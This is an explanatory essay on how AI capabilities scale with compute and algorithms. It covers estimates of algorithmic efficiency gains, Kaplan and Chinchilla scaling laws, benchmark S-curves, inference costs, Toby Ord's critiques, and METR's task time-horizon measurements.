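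To separate the effects of algorithms and hardware, researchers can run old programs on new computers and new programs on old ones. Johannes Fichte and colleagues did this with satisfiability solvers written about twenty years apart, and concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware. A commenter on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* objects that such comparisons don't show what caused the better algorithms, because researchers might never have run the experiments that led to them if computing had stayed expensive.

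The measured gain also depends on the chosen level of performance. Hernandez and Brown, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less training compute by 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that algorithms would get less credit for reaching an easier target, because old models could reach it with modest extra compute, and could get nearly all the credit for reaching a harder one. For a task that the old method couldn't learn at any realistic scale, the efficiency gain would be enormous, which is why Hernandez and Brown thought 44 might greatly understate progress.

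Whether algorithms appear to improve can depend on which old algorithm is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 per cent a year, while their gain over ordinary Transformers, assumed to be a constant twofold, doesn't grow at all. A forecaster who extrapolated the first figure could expect rapid algorithmic progress even though nobody had invented a new algorithm.

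Multiplying the gains from separate improvements is also unreliable because the improvements overlap. In the same experiments, the individual gains multiplied to 21.7 times, but the combined changes gave only 7.9 times. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found a similar gap when they trained small models with public methods and data collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12 and better model designs by a factor of 3.7, which would multiply to 44. But they estimated a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, or only about 15 times over six years.

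### How fast are language models becoming more efficient?

Three estimates of the yearly reduction in training compute are widely used. *Algorithmic progress in language models* puts it at about 3 times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a study by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, puts it at about 6 times. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts it at about 16 to 60 times.

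| Estimate | What it compares | Reduction per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Compute to reach the same prediction error, 2012 to 2023 | 3 times | 2 to 6 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Compute to reach the same combined benchmark score, among leading models | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| MIRI | Least compute that any model needed to reach a given benchmark score, 2023 to 2025 | 16 times (median) or 60 times (weighted mean) | 2 to 200, around an overall expectation of 20 |

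The range of 2 to 6 for the 2024 study comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The study covers pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. It therefore excludes gains from later training, including training that teaches models to reason at length before answering.

Ho, Denain and colleagues combined the results of 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single capability score, and assumed that

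capability = k · ln(training compute) + b

where b measures the quality of a model's algorithms and data. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because models within a family share a training method. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

Most of the uncertainty comes from k. Each family has only four models, and the families' slopes imply yearly gains of 4, 5 and 20 times. With a lower k, the formula attributes less progress to compute and more to better algorithms and data. The method also assumes that k is constant over time, which rules out the slope-changing progress that Gundlach and colleagues found.

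MIRI used a more direct method. For each of several benchmark scores, the author found the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through their compute over time. These lines are noisy because each has only a few points. One implied a 30,000-fold reduction in compute a year. Another implied only a twofold reduction, but it was based on two models released five weeks apart, and the author gave it no weight.

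A critic in the discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, were driving the result. Without them, the weighted mean fell from 57 to 44 but the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the claim. The critic still thought the method overestimated progress, partly because developers increasingly train models to do well on benchmarks. But even the critic forecast a reduction of about 13 times for one score over the following year, so a rate well above 3 seems plausible for this type of progress.

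The estimate is high mainly because it measures catching up with existing models. Once a leading model exists, other developers can train a smaller one on its answers, a technique called distillation. In an early example cited in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a distilled model kept 97 per cent of the original's capabilities using 3 per cent of its training compute. That figure leaves out the compute used to train the original, which the developer of a new leading model can't avoid. Multiplying the growth in the largest training runs by 60 would therefore greatly overestimate how fast the frontier advances.

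Developers also differ in efficiency. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) estimates that shared algorithmic progress improved efficiency 7.5-fold over its study period, while developers' own methods created differences of up to 61-fold. If the mix of developers in a data set changes over time, some of those differences can look like yearly progress.

The small models that Patel and Han trained became only 1.57 times more efficient each year. Their experiments left out later training and synthetic data (text generated by other models), and were too small to benefit fully from algorithms that work best at scale. Their figure is a reasonable estimate for small models trained with public methods, but it is probably too low for leading developers. Epoch AI's best guess for all training is 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50.

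A forecaster can extrapolate the overall trend without knowing how much compute and algorithms each contribute, as long as both keep improving at their recent rates. Their separate contributions matter if growth in compute slows. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that leading models gained 0.55 capability units a year, and that algorithms and data alone would add about 0.3 a year (uncertainty range 0.1 to 0.5) if compute were held fixed. If those gains depend on scale, the true figure could be near the bottom of that range. But Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently kept improving without much growth in training compute, which better data would explain more easily.

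## Machine learning: what more compute buys in loss and benchmark scores

Developers of language models can run controlled experiments, as Jones did with Hex. They train hundreds of small models that differ only in size, amount of training text or compute, and usually measure how much each increase reduces loss, or average prediction error.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The model's overall loss is the average over a long text. A loss of 6 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of e^(−6), or about 1 in 400, and a loss of 3 means about 1 in 20.

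### The scaling laws of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. Loss fell as a power of each resource, as long as the other resources weren't holding the model back:

L ∝ N^(−0.076), L ∝ D^(−0.095), L ∝ C^(−0.050)

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and C is training compute, assuming developers divide it optimally between a larger model and more text. Doubling compute lowers the loss by 3.4 per cent, and a tenfold increase lowers it by 11 per cent. These gains are small, but the pattern held across about eight orders of magnitude of compute, which made the loss of a larger model unusually easy to predict. *Algorithmic progress in language models* later estimated almost the same exponent, about 1/20, from models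 published by many developers.

No agreed theory explains the exponent. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it is still unclear why loss follows a power law at all. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical models, because the slope can differ between ranges of compute. A forecast for a model ten times larger than any in the data is therefore much more reliable than one for a model a million times larger.

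### What it takes to halve the loss

Ord's essay for Forethought calculates that if loss falls as compute to the power 0.05, halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05), or 2^20, times as much compute, which is about a million. If accuracy is defined as 1 divided by the loss, as Ord suggests, the compute required rises as the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a power of its size, but Ord points out that those powers are rarely higher than 3.

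The factor of a million is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, because small changes in the exponent change it greatly. Kaplan and colleagues also obtained exponents of 0.054 and 0.057 by other methods, which would reduce the factor to about 380,000 and 190,000 respectively.

In *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026) compare language models with numerical simulations in physics. Most grid-based methods have an exponent of about 2, so halving the error takes only 1.4 times the resources. Monte Carlo methods, which rely on random sampling, have an exponent of 0.5 and need four times the resources, a rate physicists already consider poor. With an exponent of 0.1, near the top of the range for language models, halving the error takes 1,024 times the resources. Succi and colleagues conclude that improving models by making them larger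 will require an unsustainable amount of energy.

Loss is a logarithm, but the comparison treats half the loss as half the error. When loss falls from 6 to 3, the probability that a model typically assigns to the correct token rises twentyfold. Small percentage changes in loss can also accompany large changes in what a model can do. By Ord's figures, compute rose about 70-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. With an exponent of 0.05, each step would have cut the loss by only 19 per cent, yet Ord himself describes both as very perceptible leaps.

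### Halving only the loss above the floor

Kaplan and colleagues recognised that their trend would have to level off, because even a perfect model would have some loss. They illustrated this by imagining random tokens added to the text, which would raise every model's loss by the same amount. The loss above the unavoidable part would then be a more meaningful measure than the total, and even a small reduction in it might be a significant improvement.

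Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, included a floor in their formula, which became known as the Chinchilla scaling law after one of their models. They fitted it to the results of more than 400 training runs:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the floor, the second term is the extra loss from a model of limited size, and the third is the extra loss from a limited amount of training. Since training takes about six operations per parameter per token, compute is about 6ND. Minimising the loss for a given amount of compute gives

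N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

With these values, both avoidable terms fall at the same rate:

L − E ∝ C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α+β)

Halving the loss above the floor therefore takes 2^(1/γ) times the compute.

The published constants had errors. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the results from the colours of points in a chart and refitted the formula. They found that the fitting program had stopped too early, and that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit much worse. The original constants implied about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas the new ones implied about 20, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues had used for Chinchilla. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives another fit, which uses a different collection of web text and assumes that α and β are equal.

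| Fit | Floor E | α | β | γ | Compute needed to halve the loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 1.69 | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.155 | 88 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.178 | 49 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1.87 | 0.353 | 0.353 | 0.176 | 51 times |

All three answers are less than a ten-thousandth of Ord's figure of one million. If compute grows fourfold a year, a millionfold increase takes ten years, and an increase of 49 to 88 times takes about three.

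When a formula includes a minimum loss that more compute cannot reduce, the factor by which compute must grow to halve the total loss depends on the starting loss. The table compares the two versions of the Chinchilla formula with Kaplan's power law. The starting losses are only illustrative, because the studies used different texts and tokens.

| Reduction in total loss | Kaplan and colleagues | Hoffmann and colleagues | Besiroglu and colleagues |
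|---|---|---|---|
| From 5 to 2.5 | 1 million times the compute | 9,000 | 5,600 |
| From 4 to 2 | 1 million | 460,000 | 1.1 million |
| From 3 to 1.5 | 1 million | Impossible | Impossible |

Ord's figure is about right for some reductions, far too high for others and meaningless for any loss below the floor. Under the formula, the best achievable loss with the compute DeepMind used for Chinchilla is only 0.16 to 0.22 above the floor, so more compute could lower the total loss by at most about 12 per cent.

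A floor on the loss bends the curve away from a straight line on logarithmic axes even if the avoidable loss follows a perfect power law, because the part that compute can't remove makes up a growing share of the total. Ord saw a bend like this in the Chinchilla results and concluded that the scaling was even worse than a power law, but a floor could also explain it.

Succi and colleagues anticipated the objection. They correctly calculate that a floor pulls the measured exponent of the total loss towards zero as models grow, and argue that large models are therefore still in the inefficient range. At Chinchilla's compute, that exponent would be below 0.02, even lower than Kaplan's. But a model that predicted text almost perfectly would also have an exponent near zero, so a low exponent can't show that scaling has failed.

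They also cite a theory in which the exponent is about 4/d, where d is the number of independent dimensions needed to describe the data. If d is around 100, the exponent is about 0.04, close to Kaplan's compute exponent. However, the theory describes an error that can fall to zero, so it should apply to the part of the loss above the floor. Chinchilla's exponent of 0.34 for model size would then imply about 12 dimensions instead of 100.

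Nobody can observe the floor, so researchers infer it by extending a curve beyond their largest models. Besiroglu and colleagues' estimate of it has a standard error of 0.03, a fifth of the avoidable loss remaining at Chinchilla's scale. The answer also depends on the models tested, since Gundlach and colleagues' small Transformers would need 1,700 times the compute.

Forecasters can use Kaplan's exponent to predict the next model's loss within the range the exponent was fitted to, and the floor calculation to estimate how quickly models approach the best possible prediction of a given text. They cannot use either to predict which tasks a model will be able to do.

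### Why benchmark scores follow S-curves

Benchmarks measure performance on tasks directly, usually as the percentage of problems solved. The score must stay between 0 and 100 per cent, so it has to flatten at both ends. How it changes in between depends on the problems.

Suppose that a model solves each problem once its effective compute passes some threshold. Its score is then the share of thresholds it has passed. If the thresholds are spread evenly over many orders of magnitude, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points, as in Cotton-Barratt's law of logarithmic returns. If most of them lie close together, the score stays near zero for a long time, rises steeply and then levels off. A common formula for such a curve is

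score = 1 / (1 + (C₅₀/C)^s)

where C₅₀ is the compute needed to score 50 per cent and s is the steepness. The table uses s = 2.

| Compute relative to C₅₀ | Score | Right answers per wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 0.32 | 9% | 0.1 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 3.2 | 91% | 10 |
| 10 | 99% | 100 |

The first tenfold increase in compute multiplies the score by 50, and the next one less than doubles it. The ratio of right to wrong answers grows as the square of compute throughout. The score gains the most percentage points in the middle of its range, where it can easily grow faster than compute.

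Benchmark scores can rise quickly. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score was about 5 per cent in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 per cent in September 2026. If training compute grew fourfold a year, it would have increased only about fivefold in those 14 months.

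The two scores come from different versions of the test. Epoch AI corrected the problem set in June 2026, after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems, and Tier 4 shrank from 50 problems to 43. Wrong answer keys may have lowered the earlier scores, but they can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of Tier 4 problems had been faulty and the 2025 models had answered all of those correctly, they would have scored below 50 per cent.

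ARC-AGI-3 tests whether AI systems can work out unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the highest score by a leading model was 0.5 per cent when the test was released in March 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September.

A straight line through the March and July scores gives a forecast of about 40 per cent for September. An S-curve through the same scores, on which the ratio of right to wrong answers grows at a constant rate, gives 60 to 66 per cent. The S-curve's success is a single case based on two points, but it illustrates why forecasters should extrapolate the odds of a right answer instead of the raw percentage.

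Scores flatten near the top of an S-curve even if models keep improving. Shukla (2025), in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, fitted such a curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, and anchored it to two models. Near the top, the gain from each tenfold increase in compute is about 3.6 times smaller than the last, which he interprets as a wall. But each tenfold increase also shrinks the remaining gap to the ceiling by a factor of 3.6, which gives an exponent of about 0.55, much higher than the exponents for loss. The curve shows that MMLU-Pro scores have little room left to rise, and a harder test could show whether the models themselves had stopped improving.

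The choice of benchmarks exaggerates both the speed of progress and its levelling-off. Researchers tend to release tests that current models fail and lose interest once models pass them, so published charts would contain many steep S-curves even if the underlying progress were slow.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, using a method that psychologists developed for human tests. Each model has a capability c. Each benchmark has a difficulty d and a steepness a, and the expected score is

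score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(c − d)))

A statistical procedure chooses the capability and difficulty values that best match all the known scores. The models don't all have to be tested on the same benchmarks, as long as enough of the benchmarks overlap. A model that does well on a hard benchmark gets a high capability, and a benchmark that strong models fail gets a high difficulty. Epoch AI then sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

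The best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates a rise of about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90 per cent faster than before. A straight line therefore fits the recent trend well, but not the whole record.

If compute grows fourfold a year and better algorithms make it three to six times more effective each year, effective compute grows 12- to 24-fold a year. A gain of 15 points a year is then 11 to 14 points for each tenfold increase in effective compute. On this scale, returns look logarithmic.

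The index has the same ambiguity as Elo ratings, because both scales turn differences into odds. If the index rises steadily, the odds of a right answer on any given benchmark grow exponentially. On FrontierMath Tier 4, the odds went from about 19 to 1 against to 41 to 1 in favour, a nearly 800-fold increase, while the index rose by about 17 points. These increases are consistent if each index point multiplies the odds on that benchmark by about 1.5.

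The index is more useful than a single benchmark for judging whether progress has sped up or slowed down, because it remains informative after one test becomes too easy. It still depends on new tests that are hard enough. When a model solves nearly all of a 43-problem benchmark, one more correct answer raises the score by 2.3 percentage points but can greatly change the estimated odds of a correct answer.

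### Compute spent at answer time

Developers can also improve results by using more compute each time a model answers. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. When OpenAI introduced o1 in 2024, it published charts in which accuracy on a mathematics contest rose in nearly straight lines with both training compute and answer-time compute.

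Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), also by Ord, points out that the horizontal axes were logarithmic. On an ordinary chart of technological progress, a logarithmic vertical axis understates exponential growth by making it look linear. A logarithmic compute axis overstates progress, because each step to the right multiplies the compute used. A straight line on such a chart means that each further percentage point takes exponentially more compute.

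Running a model repeatedly on the same problem produces similar curves. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is 10 per cent after 10 attempts, 63 per cent after 100 and over 99.9 per cent after 1,000. Ord cites experiments in which researchers ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best answer. The curves looked nearly straight between scores of about 20 and 80 per cent. This method is practical only if answers are easy to check. Ord guessed that o1 did better than repeated attempts would, but he couldn't confirm this from the charts, partly because OpenAI had left the numbers off the compute axis.

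The results of o1's successor, o3, on the original ARC-AGI puzzles were also hard to interpret. The best score was 32 per cent for o1 and 88 per cent for o3. But the version of o3 that scored 88 per cent used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest o1 and cost about $3,000 per puzzle, while a person would do one for $3. No version of o3 cost the same as any version of o1, and OpenAI had trained o3 specifically for the test. Ord (2025) later noted that the estimated cost of the cheaper o3 version had risen from $20 to $200 per puzzle, so $3,000 was probably too low for the expensive one.

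Ord expected the cost to fall about fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold in five years. But by July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation had verified a score of 98 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 per puzzle. The cost had been $3,000 less than two years earlier, so it had fallen more than 5,000-fold. The first price of this new capability was therefore a very poor guide to its later price. Other tasks may not have become cheaper as quickly, because developers had good reason to work on such a famous test.

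In a separate study of prices, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the tests on frontier models rises 3- to 18-fold a year. Both can be true because newer frontier models reach higher scores and do more computation for each answer. If prices fall as fast for those new scores, reaching them a year earlier would have cost 15 to 180 times as much as the frontier runs of that earlier year. Cost therefore rises steeply with score at any one time, even though the cost of reaching a given score falls quickly.

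Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) also gives a very rough estimate that the cost of reaching a given score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. For example, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27 per cent on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. At the fastest rate in the range, a task that first costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later. The decline may slow, because very small models may never have strong general abilities. Benchmarks may also overstate the abilities of cheap models trained on larger models' answers.

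Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, distinguishes the compute used to run reasoning models from the compute used to train them by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from its successes. In OpenAI's charts for o1, using 100 times more compute to answer questions raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 per cent, while using 100 times more for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning would need about 10,000 times more compute to match the larger gain.

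Epoch AI is right to distrust that figure. It depends on a few points from charts without numbers, and the rounded accuracies above would give about 4,000. A better training method can also change the slope. In a much smaller experiment that Epoch AI cites, one method gained more than twice as much as another from the same increase in compute. But Epoch AI agrees with Ord that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to make good use of longer answers. Users pay for the extra length with every answer, unlike training, which is a one-time cost to developers.

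### Ord's reconciliation

Ord thinks AI's progress per year has been impressive but its progress per unit of compute has been poor. Companies could keep progress going because the largest early training runs cost little compared with what a large company could afford, so they could increase spending thousands of times over. He also accepts that financial returns may grow much faster than technical measures of quality. If a small improvement lets a model take over a valuable job, an enormous increase in compute can still be a good investment.

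In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), a reader named Ben West raised OpenAI's argument that exponentially rising costs are justified because they bring exponentially rising value. OpenAI had published charts in which its compute and revenue both roughly tripled each year. Ord doubted that compute was driving revenue, because revenue would then have to scale with compute to a power of almost exactly 1, despite changes in training methods, customers and competition. He thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute the company could buy. If so, a forecaster can't use the charts to predict how revenue would change if OpenAI suddenly bought ten times as much compute.

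Ord's critics have a stronger argument: the price of a given capability falls over time, and this fall has already outpaced his forecast for o3. This weakens his claim that high running costs will be a lasting burden, but advancing the frontier still takes exponentially more compute. He expects the contribution of extra compute to AI progress to fall by about half as training text runs out and reinforcement learning and answer-time compute become too expensive to keep multiplying. He accepts that new methods could take over, with several S-curves combining into one long upward trend.

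In February 2026, he predicted only a little slowing that year and an appreciable slowdown from 2027. The Epoch index rose at about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, so there is no sign of slowing yet, but the larger slowdown he forecast from 2027 is still untested. The index also doesn't account for the cost of each answer. Ord noted in the same discussion that scores on such benchmarks could keep rising simply because developers spend more on each attempt. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* makes the same objection to charts of time horizons, which show how long a task an AI system can complete but not the cost of completing it.

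## Task length: how small gains in accuracy can become exponential gains

Loss and most benchmark scores measure how well a model handles one short problem. But much paid work consists of long chains of steps, and a slightly better model may complete a much longer chain without a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) argues that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

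### From step accuracy to task length

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, regardless of what happened before, and that a single error ruins the whole task. It then completes a task of H steps with probability p^H. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and taking logarithms gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a task that the model completes half the time, H = ln(0.5) / ln(p).

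| Step accuracy | Errors per 10,000 steps | Steps completed half the time | Steps completed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | 7 | 2 |
| 99% | 100 | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 50 | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 1 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising the accuracy of each step, p, from 99 to 99.5 per cent doubles the length of task that can be completed half the time. Raising it from 99.5 to 99.9 per cent multiplies that length by five, although the gain in percentage points is smaller. When errors are rare, ln(p) is close to −(1 − p), so the length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate.

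For task length to double every seven months, the error rate therefore has to halve every seven months. Accuracy might rise from 99 per cent to 99.5, 99.75 and then 99.875, which on a chart would look like progress running out. But repeated halving is hard to sustain. If one step in 1,000 fails for a reason that more compute can't fix, the task length completed half the time can never exceed 693 steps. The formula converts error rates into task lengths, much as Elo points can be converted into odds. It explains how task length can grow exponentially while gains in accuracy shrink, but gives no reason to expect error rates to keep falling.

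If errors per step fell in proportion to the avoidable part of a language model's loss, doubling the length of the tasks it can complete would take 49 to 88 times the compute under the Chinchilla formula. Nobody has shown that errors per step and loss fall together, so task length has to be measured separately.

### An experiment with running sums

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The main experiment used seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

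All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one error in more than half of its runs. A constant accuracy of 95.5 per cent per turn would produce about the same result. Qwen3-32B was well above that on the first turn, so its accuracy must have fallen as it went on. Larger models lasted longer, and the gains didn't appear to diminish with size. Sinha and colleagues declined to fit a scaling law because they had at most four model sizes per family.

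The decline could have come from the growing length of the conversation or from the models reacting to their own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues set the share of wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. With a fully correct record, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters remained nearly perfect. Adding errors to the record made even these large models less accurate. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, which may be why a record full of errors leads to more errors.

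Reasoning before answering removed this effect in the Qwen3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested. These models had learned through reinforcement learning to reason, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Asking ordinary models to think step by step didn't remove the effect, and asking them to recheck their totals gave mixed results. Deleting old turns helped, but this only works when the latest total contains all the information required for the next step.

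Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could add no more than six numbers, while DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 could add over 100. The table shows the longest sums that four leading models got right at least 80 per cent of the time, and the constant accuracy per step that would produce the same result.

| Model | Steps | Equivalent step accuracy |
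|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |

A difference in accuracy of less than 0.2 percentage points corresponds to an 18-fold difference in task length. These accuracies are only equivalents, because a reasoning model can catch its own mistakes. A sum can also be split into parts and done in parallel, so Sinha and colleagues repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to split. Again, models managed almost nothing without reasoning and far more with it.

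### Where the assumptions fail

Errors in real work can often be repaired. If a model gets 99 per cent of steps right and repairs nine in ten of its errors, only one step in 1,000 leaves a lasting error. The length of task it can complete half the time then rises tenfold, from 69 steps to 693, even though it makes mistakes just as often.

Errors can also lead to further errors. Sinha and colleagues examined annotated failures from three tests of AI agents (models that take actions with tools). They judged that the effect in their experiment resembled about 20 per cent of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistance, 33 per cent on a simulated shopping site and 48 per cent in a text-based household. The figures are rough because it's often unclear which step in a task was wrong.

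The assumption that every step is equally hard is the least realistic. If it held, a model would have the same chance of success on all tasks of the same length. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, tested GPT-5 on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Making fewer random slips would help GPT-5 on the tasks with mixed results, but the tasks it always failed probably required an ability it lacked. The formula therefore suits repetitive work better than research or engineering.

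### METR's time horizon

METR measures the length of a task in human working time instead of steps. It pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the average human time. The agent's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

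The time horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long an agent can work by itself. Agents usually complete tasks much faster than people do. METR excludes work that is long only because it repeats something short. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each take one.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the measure and found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The paper attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. This supports Sinha and colleagues' emphasis on reliability, but not their simplifying assumption that every error is fatal.

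In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with a larger set of 228 tasks. The doubling time was 196 days over the whole period (3.6-fold growth a year), 131 days since 2023 (7-fold) and 89 days since 2024 (17-fold). The choice of tasks affected the result. With the old tasks and a slightly different set of models, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days (10-fold).

The first five horizons in the table come from that update, and the last from Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

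| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

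METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, so its current values differ somewhat from those it published in January.

The last interval is wide because Claude Opus 4.6 could do nearly all the tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the rest. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, concluded that the apparent acceleration might be real or a statistical artefact.

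Progress was still faster than the long-run trend predicted. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, calculated that the trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised her own forecast to 24 hours. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Cotra didn't take that figure literally, but she no longer believed her forecasts for software.

In November 2026, METR published new measurements that included much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the earlier doubling time at four months. It reports that some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models did worse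 on tasks that require judgement. METR's staff considered none of the new tests of AI systems that models designed useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Research compute as the input

A trend in calendar time doesn't reveal how much the horizon depends on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, connected the two with a simple model:

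Y = F(A·C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so A·C is effective compute. F is the returns curve. The second equation describes how researchers improve algorithms by running experiments with compute E. The constant λ sets how much researchers gain from extra experiments, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

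If E grows at a steady rate, algorithms eventually improve at λ/β times that rate. Suppose that training and experimental compute both grow at rate g, and that F is a power law with exponent η. The horizon then grows at the rate

η · (1 + λ/β) · g

The growth of the horizon is therefore proportional to the growth of compute. If compute grows half as fast, so does the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimate that η is about 0.45. With the algorithms held fixed, ten times the training compute multiplies the horizon by 2.8, and doubling the horizon takes 4.6 times the compute. They cite a separate estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β. Together, the two estimates imply that the horizon grows about 0.9 times as fast as research compute. This is close to what happened at OpenAI from 2018 to 2025, when its research compute and its models' horizon grew at nearly the same rate.

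This growth is almost proportional, much closer to it than the exponents for loss would suggest. But it includes the benefit of better algorithms, and it depends on measuring output as task length. The historical match is also weak evidence of causation, for the same reason as in chess.

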